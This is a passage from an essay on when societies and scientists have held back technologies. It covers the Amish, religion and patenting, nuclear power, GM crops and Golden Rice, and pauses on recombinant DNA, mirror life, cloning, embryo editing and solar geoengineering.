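These restrictions have lasted for more than a century, and the community has grown under them. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimated that North America had about 411,000 Amish in 2025, up from about 178,000 in 2000. Few outsiders join, so the growth comes from large families and from the roughly 85% of children who choose to be baptised as adults. At that rate, a couple with six children adds about five Amish adults to the next generation.

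The figures show that the Amish can sustain their way of life, but not that the rules on technology cause people to stay. Anyone who leaves risks losing close ties with relatives and has to find work with only eight years of schooling. In Ohio, some of the strictest groups keep a larger share of their children than the more permissive New Order Amish. This may be because strict rules strengthen commitment, or because leaving is harder for people with less contact with the outside world.

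Selective adoption among the Amish also depends on the society around them. They refuse military service and rely on the United States for defence. They hire neighbours to drive them, buy tools from ordinary manufacturers and sell furniture and food to outsiders. In 1989 the paediatrician Holmes Morton founded the Clinic for Special Children in Lancaster County, which uses genetic testing to diagnose inherited diseases that are unusually common among the Amish and their Mennonite neighbours. Amish families hold auctions to help pay for it. They can therefore refuse grid electricity at home while benefiting from medicine that depends on it.

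American law also accommodates the Amish. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of the Amish and similar groups from Social Security, and in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish children to attend school after the eighth grade. Such exemptions put little burden on other Americans, since the Amish make up only about 0.1% of the population. A whole country that adopted their rules would have to provide its own defence, hospitals and machinery. Tokugawa Japan had no larger society to rely on, but distance and peace gave it some of the same protection until 1853.

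### Forbidden fruits

A religious majority that controls a government can try to stop other people from inventing things, which the Amish do not do. Economists Roland Bénabou, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni model this possibility in *Forbidden Fruits* (2022; working paper 2015). In their model, scientific discoveries raise productivity but sometimes weaken religious belief. The government can let a discovery spread or suppress it, and religious leaders can try to adapt their doctrine to fit the discovery.

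A simplified example shows why countries that start with similar opportunities may develop very differently. Suppose that 60% of voters are religious and that each of them values religious life at 30 units. A discovery would raise everyone's income by 10 units but halve the value of religious life. Each religious voter would lose 15 units to gain 10, so the majority would support suppressing it. If religious leaders could limit the loss to 5 units by adapting their doctrine, the same voters would accept the discovery.

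If a secular government lets the discovery spread before anyone adapts the doctrine, religious life is then worth 15 to each believer. A second discovery of the same kind would reduce that value by only 7.5, so believers would now accept it for an extra 10 in income. Believers in a country that had suppressed the first discovery would still oppose the second. The beliefs that make people want suppression therefore persist where discoveries are suppressed and gradually weaken where discoveries are tolerated.

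Bénabou, Ticchi and Vindigni find three long-run outcomes. In the "Western European" outcome, science advances freely and religion declines. In a theocracy, the government blocks discoveries that threaten belief, so religion stays strong and knowledge stagnates. The "American" outcome lies between these, and usually combines scientific progress with stable religious belief because churches keep adapting their doctrines. Even there, rising inequality can lead some of the rich to seek lower taxes by allying with the religious poor and, in return, starting to block discoveries.

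Their main empirical finding is that more religious countries produce fewer patents per person, as do more religious American states. Across countries, the relationship remains after they account for differences such as income, population, higher education and the legal protection of patents. Their companion article, *Religion and Innovation* (2015), used surveys of individuals and found that religious people generally had less favourable attitudes to science, new ideas and risk.

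These are correlations, and the model predicts influence in both directions. Religious voters may block science, and science may weaken religion. Either effect would produce the pattern in the patent figures. The figures also count inventions, not decisions about whether to use them. Keeping a telephone in a shed doesn't reduce the number of patents a district files, and a country with very few patents can still import every new machine.

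## How far did public fear hold back nuclear power and genetically modified crops?

Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops had more ways to fight a technology than Ottoman copyists or Chinese boatmen did. They could vote in referendums, go to court, boycott products and press regulators for stricter rules. They were also fighting technologies already in use, which companies, workers and customers wanted to keep.

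### Nuclear power: forecasts and refusals

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, expected the country to have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. A large reactor has a capacity of roughly one gigawatt. A year later the commission lowered its forecast but still expected reactors to supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, according to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts. Reactors have supplied only about 20% since the late 1980s. According to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025), power companies added 44 gigawatts in the 1970s, 52 in the 1980s and 6 in the 1990s, but only 3 between 2000 and 2024.

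Three accidents shaped public opinion of nuclear power. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, killing nobody. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned for days. The blast killed two workers, and 47 emergency workers later died of radiation exposure, according to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. A United Nations-backed study projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. In 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation, but the evacuation killed many more people.

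Austrians rejected nuclear power before any of these accidents. In November 1978, 50.5% of voters opposed opening a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and parliament then banned nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, after Chernobyl, and the country closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011. Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima and closed its last three reactors in April 2023. By contrast, France still generates about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

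Worldwide, public fear mainly confined nuclear power to certain countries, and some countries that refused reactors still benefit from them. Italy, for example, imports electricity from France. In the United States, fear delayed new reactors. No company there started building one between 1978 and 2013 that it later finished.

### From protest to lost learning

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, explains how American protesters could have had this effect without winning a national ban. In the early 1960s, local opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California, and similar protests elsewhere grew into national organisations. Regulators then tightened safety rules, often while plants were half built, so companies had to redo finished work. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and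 cost nine times as much, and companies stopped ordering them.

Heninger is unsure whether activists intended to make reactors unaffordable or regulators had no reason to care about cost. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* adds that regulators are blamed if they approve something that fails but get little credit if it goes well. They can therefore keep adding rules even if no protesters ask for them.

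Finally, public resistance can affect how a technology develops, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Economists measure this with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total production doubles. At a rate of 23%, each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.77, and four doublings reduce it to about 35% of the original. If people block deployment, production takes longer to double and the technology stays expensive, which gives buyers another reason to refuse it.

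Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, calculated these rates for seven countries from construction costs excluding interest. In each of the six that started early, costs fell and later rose.

| Country | Learning rate before the reversal | Learning rate after it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | -94% |
| Germany | 28% | -82% |
| Japan | 35% | -56% |
| India | 7% | -54% |
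| France | 34% | -28% |
| Canada | 27% | -23% |
| South Korea | (started in 1972) | 33% |

A rate of -94% means that costs almost doubled with each doubling of the world's capacity. Lang estimates that if the early American trend had continued, a reactor in 2015 would have cost $349 per kilowatt of capacity instead of $3,881. He also estimates that if the world had kept adding 30 gigawatts a year after 1985, nuclear power could have replaced enough coal to prevent 4.2 million deaths by 2015, or 9.5 million if construction had kept accelerating.

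These estimates extrapolate over decades and depend on generous assumptions. Lang assumes that coal causes 60 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. Heninger uses 25, which would reduce the 4.2 million to about 1.7 million. Manufacturers also sold some reactors at fixed prices in the 1960s and lost money on them, so early cost figures may make nuclear power look cheaper than it was.

The order of events is a more serious problem for the chain. American costs started rising in the late 1960s, but the capacity that companies worldwide began building each year did not peak until 1976. A shortage of new plants cannot have caused a rise that started years earlier, though it may explain why costs never came down again.

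Lang did not investigate what caused the reversal, but he thinks a likely root cause was growing concern about safety, "fanned by the anti-nuclear protest movement", and the official response to it. The French figures are partly evidence against this explanation. Protesters had much less success in France than in America or Germany, but costs still rose there, though far more slowly. Costs did fall after 1970 in South Korea, which came late to nuclear power.

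### Did regulation raise costs tenfold?

AI Impacts claims that safety oversight raised the cost of building American nuclear plants "by a factor of ten". Heninger gives a similar figure, a ninefold increase, but he compares costs in two periods, and other things also changed between them.

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues divided the cost of a common American reactor design into 61 items. They found that 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. The reactor design had not changed. Government records from the time attribute the increase to a growing number of safety rules and constant redesign and rework, but also to workers' low morale and managers' preoccupation with inspections. In one survey, skilled workers were unproductive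 for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials or another crew was in the way.

To separate the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff interfering with construction, another 30% to research and redesign, and most of the rest to declining performance on site. If the 30% for interference applied to all of Heninger's ninefold increase, direct interference alone would have made reactors about 3.4 times as expensive. This estimate is rough at best, because the shell's direct costs were only 3 to 4% of the cost of a plant, the study starts after prices had already risen steeply, and some of the redesign was also for safety.

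*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports evidence, which it describes as only suggestive, that local opposition raised the cost of building nuclear plants. In its data, American states with more environmentalist politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. Expensive labour or poor management across the whole construction industry would probably have raised the cost of both.

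Management has remained a problem even with political support. The budget for two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, the only ones the United States has both begun and finished since the 1970s, rose from $14 billion to $35 billion. A former director of the project, who is not a neutral source, blames contracts, organisation and management in the Washington Examiner.

Growth in demand for electricity also slowed. In the 1960s American consumption grew by about 7% a year, which doubles it every ten years. Vine's *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* reports that growth in energy use fell to 1 or 2% a year after the 1973 oil crisis. At 2%, doubling takes 35 years. Companies had ordered reactors expecting faster growth. By September 1974, more than four years before Three Mile Island, they had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear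 Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They eventually cancelled about 120 reactors.

Protest and regulation contributed to the slowdown in American nuclear power, but nobody has shown that they raised costs tenfold. Many of the cancelled reactors would have had too few customers even at the old price.

### What Chernobyl changed

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) give fear a larger part in the later decline. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, they found that the number of nuclear plants grew much more slowly after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a commentary on the study, concludes that Chernobyl ended construction in the United States. That is hard to reconcile with Heninger's dates, because the reactors that opened there in the 1980s came from old orders, and new orders had dried up before 1986.

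There is better evidence that the Chernobyl accident changed opinions. Rain deposited its fallout on some parts of Sweden but not others. Mehic (2023), in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, found that voters in municipalities with more fallout were more likely to support the Green Party, even after he accounted for their earlier views on nuclear power. Opposition to nuclear power also grew in those places, mostly among people who followed the local news closely.

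Makarin and colleagues argue that the coal, oil and gas industries exploited this fear. After Chernobyl, these industries gave more money to members of the US Congress, and those who received it became more likely to vote against nuclear power. British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to raise other safety issues. As with New Jersey's petrol stations, some opponents were protecting their livelihoods and others sincerely objected.

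### The cost of Germany's phase-out

Germany provides the clearest evidence on who bore the consequences of rejecting nuclear power, because it closed working plants whose output researchers could measure. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly data to predict what every power plant would have produced had the reactors closed after 2011 stayed open, then compared this with actual production. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even allowing for faster investment in renewables.

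In a working paper, Jarvis and his co-authors put the cost of the closures at about $12 billion a year, including the value of 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The final version, published three years later (Jarvis 2022), gives a range of €3 to €8 billion a year. Those deaths account for most of the cost in both versions, so the total depends heavily on the monetary value assigned to a life. Heninger, using the working paper, puts the benefit from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents at only $0.2 billion a year. An accident would have to be far more likely or more damaging than the researchers assumed for the benefits of the closures to match their cost.

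People who breathed the smoke from coal plants bore most of this cost, and households and businesses paid higher electricity prices. Yet *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident but cannot trace a particular death from lung disease to a particular power station. Supporters may also have had in mind a benefit that the comparison leaves out. The same movement pressed for early subsidies for solar and wind power, which helped make both cheaper worldwide.

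### Did the fear make reactors safer?

Heninger puts deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity at 0.03 for nuclear power, about 3 for gas and 25 for coal. Critics of the anti-nuclear movement take such figures as proof that the fear was misplaced. But today's reactors have been subject to stricter rules for decades, so part of their safety record may result from the regulation these critics complain about.

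Nuclear power had faults to fix. Three Mile Island led to fundamental changes in American regulation and to a system in which nuclear companies inspect one another. After Chernobyl, engineers modified the other Soviet reactors of the same type to correct design flaws that had contributed to the disaster. Bauer's comparison of resistance with pain fits these reforms fairly well, but the accidents themselves were the main signal, and engineers might have acted without any protests.

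Fear also made nuclear power less safe in one way. Makarin and colleagues found that as democracies stopped building reactors, they kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and these older plants had more accidents. They estimate that the decline in construction after Chernobyl cost the world 318 million years of life through air pollution, but warn readers not to take the number literally. They could not measure the benefit of avoiding meltdowns that might otherwise have happened.

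There is therefore a strong case for some additional regulation, particularly of plants like Chernobyl, but a much weaker one for closing sound reactors while coal plants are still running, as Germany did.

### The nuclear revival of 2025 and 2026

American support for nuclear power has since risen to its highest level in years, according to The Capitol Forum's *Nuclear Won't Save the AI Buildout*. In 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law and Italy's government drafted a bill to allow new reactors. Taiwan, however, closed its last reactor that May.

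Technology companies have become important backers of nuclear power because their data centres need constant electricity. CSIS's *AI Makes Nuclear Viable, Not Yet Inevitable* cites estimates that American data centres will require at least 50 gigawatts of additional supply by 2030. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner is preparing to reopen, and Google has a similar arrangement for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Few other closed plants could be restarted, so further growth requires new reactors. Some companies are backing small modular ones, but Pendleton and Schussler point out that these have yet to overcome the usual difficulties of a first model.

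Nuclear construction has recovered more slowly than public opinion. AEI's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* counted more than 80 reactors under construction worldwide and none in the United States. Countries that build the same design repeatedly keep their suppliers and experienced crews, but the United States let many of its own disperse. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, notes that China's nuclear generation has grown by almost 800% in twenty years while America's has stayed level. Public opinion can change in a few years, but training welders and rebuilding a supply chain takes longer, so past resistance can still limit construction after the public has changed its mind.

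AI Impacts goes further and says that countries are still building reactors to designs from before 1970. That is true of the basic types. China's experimental molten salt reactor, for instance, follows an American one that ran from 1965 to 1969. But unlike the older plants, the Vogtle reactors have a cooling system that works without pumps in an emergency. Development slowed but did not stop. Heninger has used this history to argue that regulation could hold back AI too.

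Nuclear power still faces opposition. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects to weakening safety rules to suit AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that communities may resist new plants if they bear the risks and get few of the benefits. An accident at a reopened plant could also weaken the new support for nuclear power.

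### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by inserting genes, often from another species, into a plant. American farmers began planting such crops on a large scale in 1996, mostly soya and maize that could survive a weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. European shoppers encountered them at a bad time. That March, the British government had admitted that people were probably dying from eating beef infected with "mad cow disease", after officials had insisted for years that beef was safe. Campaigners pulled up trial crops, newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food", and by 1999 large supermarket chains were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

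The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in 1998, although no law required it to. In June 1999 five governments, led by France and Denmark, declared that they would block approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing ingredients, and others supported them in part. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. By then the new rules had taken effect and approvals had resumed, with the European Commission allowing imports of a GM sweetcorn in May 2004.

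European farmers still grow almost no GM crops. According to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, farmers planted 71.5 million hectares of them in the United States in 2019, 52.8 million in Brazil and 24 million in Argentina. The EU had about 0.11 million, all of it insect-resistant maize in Spain and Portugal. Since 2015 EU governments have been able to ban cultivation without giving scientific evidence of harm, and seventeen quickly did.

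Public resistance has restricted GM crops in Europe but has not kept them out of the food supply. Europe imports around 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, mostly GM, to feed animals. Meat, milk and eggs from these animals do not need a GM label, so many people who would refuse GM food eat products that depend on GM crops.

Europe's refusal of GM crops also influenced what other countries grew. In 2004 Monsanto, then the leading GM seed company, shelved a weedkiller-resistant wheat because North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. Such resistance led companies to concentrate on animal feed and cotton, which met less opposition than bread. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize sent as food aid during a severe shortage, citing health concerns and the risk to its exports.

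Blocked deployment slowed the development of genetically modified crops less than that of nuclear power. BASF, a German chemical company, moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina in 2012 because so few Europeans would accept its products, but it continued the research. Seed companies had enough customers in the Americas to pay for new varieties, and a new variety, unlike a reactor, doesn't need a local construction industry. Minor crops and poor farmers lost more because their markets are too small to cover the cost of approval.

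In a 2014 review of 147 studies, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that GM crops had, on average, raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%, with larger gains in developing countries. Farmers who went without them may have missed these gains, though the averages cover such different crops and places that they are a poor guide to any one farm. The US National Academies found in 2016 that GM crops had not visibly sped up the growth of American yields, and that heavy reliance on one weedkiller had produced resistant weeds. It also found no good evidence that GM food was more dangerous to eat than other food.

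That finding weakens the main health objection, but campaigners were right that controls sometimes failed. In 2000 a coalition including Friends of the Earth had taco shells tested and found StarLink, a GM maize that American regulators had approved only for animal feed because it might cause allergies in people. Companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested people who had reported reactions and found no sign that they were allergic to StarLink, but regulators still stopped approving crops for animal feed alone. The protest exposed a real fault, and companies and regulators corrected it without a ban on growing GM crops.

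### Golden Rice

Golden Rice has become the standard example of the harm that opposition to GM crops can do. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced it in 2000 as a way to help children whose diet contains too little vitamin A, a deficiency that blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year and kills many of them. They added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the rice, and in 2013 protesters destroyed a trial field in the Philippines. No country approved it for planting until the Philippines did in 2021. In April 2024 a court there revoked the permit, ruling that the government had not shown that the rice was safe.

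The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because golden rice was delayed. The estimate depends on the rice having been ready to plant early in that decade, and it probably was not. The first version contained little beta-carotene, researchers did not produce a much richer one until 2005, and the line that breeders then chose yielded poorly, so they had to switch to another. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who have studied the project, attribute more of the delay to these problems than to activists.

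Golden Rice has been delayed and so tightly confined that hardly anyone eats it. Opponents caused part of the delay before 2021 and most of it since the 2024 ruling, which came after breeders had a usable crop. The delay harms poor children, few of whose parents had any say in the dispute, although vitamin capsules and a more varied diet can also prevent vitamin A deficiency.

### The EU's new rules on gene editing

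Gene editing, a newer method, lets breeders alter a plant's own genes without adding any from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM law covered gene-edited plants too, which kept most of them from European farmers. Many scientists objected that breeders could legally use radiation to cause random mutations without going through the same checks.

In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and member governments provisionally agreed to relax EU rules on plants made with new genomic techniques. Plants with changes that conventional breeding could also have produced would be exempt from most GM rules, and only their seed would need a label. Plants with more extensive changes would stay under the existing rules, and governments could still ban farmers from growing them. Crops edited to survive weedkillers would also stay under the existing rules,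 which reflects one of the original objections to GM farming.

Under the agreement, the law will apply two years after it enters into force, so European farmers cannot use the easier route until at least 2028, thirty years after the approvals stopped.

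## When have scientists and governments held back before a technology was built?

A small number of scientists can sometimes stop a technology at the research stage without any public protest. At that stage it has no customers and few defenders, and it may depend on a few dozen laboratories that share funders, journals and conferences. Campaigners against nuclear reactors and GM crops, by contrast, faced companies that had already invested in those technologies. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly affect other people.

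### Recombinant DNA and mirror life

In 1971 the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found an easy way to join DNA from different species, so many more laboratories could soon try similar experiments. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment: those that could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and those that used DNA from tumour viruses. The request had no legal force, but no breach of it is known.

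About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary lab practice, while riskier ones needed sealed cabinets and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the dangers seemed smaller. By 1982 regulators had approved insulin made by modified bacteria.

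The pause lasted about seven months and was easy to accept because the scientists expected to be allowed to continue. They discussed safety but not biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. Critics have argued that the scientists were partly trying to stop legislators from making the rules. If so, they did not entirely succeed, because in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It lifted the moratorium only after a panel of residents studied the question for several months.

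Biologists are now attempting a longer pause on mirror life. Living things build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. Some of the 38 had been working towards a mirror cell. The group thought one was at least ten years away, and recommended that nobody make one without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

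The US government published a policy against high-risk biological research in July 2026. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) reports that a footnote in the policy lists creating mirror organisms as prohibited work. The policy mostly does not restrict purely computational research.

Scientists have given up little so far by holding back. Mirror molecules may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without creating a whole organism, and no company's income depends on a mirror bacterium. The agreement will be harder to keep if the work becomes easy, because many more laboratories would then have to follow it, including some in countries with no such rule.

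### Human cloning after Dolly

Scientists at the Roslin Institute announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Within two weeks, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off. In January 1998, nineteen European countries signed a protocol against cloning human beings. Britain passed a ban in 2001, after a court ruled that existing embryo law did not cover clones. The US Congress never passed one. Almost all its members opposed cloning babies, but they could not agree on whether to let scientists clone embryos for research.

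France and Germany proposed a worldwide ban on cloned babies in 2001, but no treaty resulted because the United States and many other countries wanted to ban cloning for research too. In March 2005 the United Nations General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which called on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning that were incompatible with human dignity. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it and said that its research policy would not change.

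The only well-known claim to have cloned a human came in December 2002 from Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity. Clonaid never produced a DNA test. Cloning primates has also proved difficult. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They had implanted 79 embryos made with cells from a foetus in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. The two monkeys they cloned from adult cells soon died.

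Disgust, danger and lack of demand could each explain why nobody has cloned a person. In Gallup's polls since 2001, fewer than one in five Americans have called human cloning morally acceptable, while about a third have accepted cloning animals. The monkey results would deter most doctors, whatever they thought of the ethics. Infertile couples can already use donated eggs or sperm, so few people need a clone, although some owners pay about $50,000 to clone a dog. Because all three reasons discourage human cloning, we can learn little from it about how well disgust would restrain people if the procedure became safe and many wanted it.

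### Heritable genome editing

Genome editing changes selected parts of a person's DNA. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to create such children before researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it.

Despite other scientists' restraint, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited human embryos to make them resistant to HIV, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls. Their father had the virus, but clinics already had a reliable way to keep it from reaching an embryo, so the girls faced an unknown risk for little benefit. A third edited child was born in 2019. Hunt (2026) explains in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that He Jiankui's tool cuts both strands of DNA, and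 that in other embryos it has caused large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome.

Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The informal agreement among scientists had failed to stop him, but nobody has credibly reported another edited baby since. Hunt counts 70 countries that prohibit the practice. In the United States, Darnovsky (2019) reports in *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification*, a clause in the federal budget has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering such trials since 2015. Congress has to renew the clause every year, or it lapses.

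Companies began to test this restraint in 2025. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three American startups that wanted to edit embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. The first two soon closed, blaming lack of money and internal conflict, according to an article on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing. In March 2026 Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that the new company tests editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos, and that Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift the ban. Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026) says she has also pointed to state "Right to Try"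 laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the ban.

Many of the companies and scientists who develop gene therapies for existing patients oppose these plans. In May 2025 three of their organisations called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. ISCT (2025), an international society for the field, cited too little evidence of safety, few cases in which editing would be useful, and no global agreement on the ethics. The three groups repeated their position that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after news reports about the startups. Their members also have a commercial reason to worry, because a scandal over edited babies could damage trust in ordinary gene therapy. The moratorium has no legal force, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the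 human germline*. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that two bioethicists called for enforceable international rules in October 2026.

### Disgust, danger or lack of demand?

If danger is the main reason for the ban on edited babies, safer methods should weaken it, and there are signs that this is happening. A newer technique called base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* reports that researchers at Columbia University used it on early human embryos in June 2026 with notable precision. Amander Clark, a biologist in Los Angeles who was not involved in the research, told Hunt that six years earlier she had considered editing embryos a "non-starter", but that medical use now seemed possible in future. Hunt adds that scientists still see major obstacles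 to editing embryos safely.

Scientists may support the ban on editing less firmly than their public statements suggest. A Boston reporter, whose article the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, heard from researchers who secretly thought it was time to relax but were too timid to say so.

Disgust at heritable editing appears weaker than disgust at cloning, at least when the purpose is to prevent disease. A July 2026 newsletter from the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) lists a survey in Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy that highlights findings suggesting public support for heritable editing. It also summarises a *Guardian* editorial, which noted that most of the bans rest on safety concerns and argued that there are strong ethical reasons for them too. Kass, who saw wisdom in repugnance at cloning, would presumably agree. Many people who accept editing to prevent disease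 may still object to using it to make children taller or cleverer.

Demand for embryo editing is small, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can use in vitro fertilisation and choose an embryo that has not inherited it. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, says editing would help only a fraction of a fraction of a fraction of people. TecnoAndroid describes one couple it might help. The man carries a variant that causes a degenerative nerve disease, and after three rounds of treatment the couple had eight otherwise normal embryos, but only three lacked the variant. They want three or four children, and not every embryo leads to a birth. Demand could grow if parents wanted to enhance their children. NPR notes that companies already screen embryos for IQ and height.

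The main barrier to heritable editing therefore seems to be its danger, though limited demand also contributes. A ban based on danger may not last once the danger passes, as Kass found when in vitro fertilisation became routine.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The method researchers discuss most is spraying fine particles into the stratosphere from aircraft. AI Impacts estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year directly, plus up to about $100 billion in side effects such as lower output from solar panels. By mid-century it could prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of climate damage a year.

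The temptation for any one government is much smaller. AI Impacts puts the net benefit to a large country at around $10 billion a year, at most 1% of the global total. A coastal city could build sea walls for the same money or less, and an oil company that tried to cool the planet might lose access to important markets. The estimate also assumes that spraying would work well and carry much smaller risks than continued warming. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that in September 2025 over 40 experts concluded that geoengineering had very little chance of working and would probably do serious harm. Their study dealt with schemes for the polar regions, so it does not refute the global estimate, but it shows how uncertain the benefits are.

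Climate scientists resisted geoengineering before most of the public had heard of it. Until 2006 they had a taboo against publishing on the subject, and only one or two papers appeared each year. That year Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an essay arguing for research. By 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year. His prestige had been enough to break the taboo on publishing, but resistance to outdoor experiments continued.

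AI Impacts counts two attempts at outdoor experiments on stratospheric spraying between 2010 and early 2023, neither of which went ahead. In Britain, researchers planned to spray water from a balloon one kilometre up. They cancelled the test in 2012 after protests from environmental groups and a dispute over a patent. Harvard scientists hoped to fly a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021 to test their equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, as did Swedish environmental groups. The project's advisory committee recommended a delay, and Harvard abandoned the experiment in 2024.

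AI Impacts considers the lack of such experiments the main obstacle to geoengineering. Governments will not use it without evidence about its risks, and opponents cite the missing evidence as a reason to block the research that could provide it. This criticism of opponents is partly fair, because a small release could show how particles behave in the stratosphere, though not how ten years of spraying would affect the monsoon. Opponents may also reasonably fear that each successful test would make full-scale use more likely.

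Private firms have been less willing to wait. Make Sunsets, an American startup, releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. The amounts are far too small to affect the climate, but Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after the company launched balloons there, and the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from it in April 2025. Stardust, an American-Israeli company developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million in October 2025. Public funding has also grown. In May 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments.

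The US state of Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Some of the support for these laws is cultural resistance based on the false belief that aircraft are already secretly spraying chemicals on the population, but the laws also stop real experiments. They do not bind other countries, and particles that aircraft release into the stratosphere spread around the world.

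### Human challenge trials

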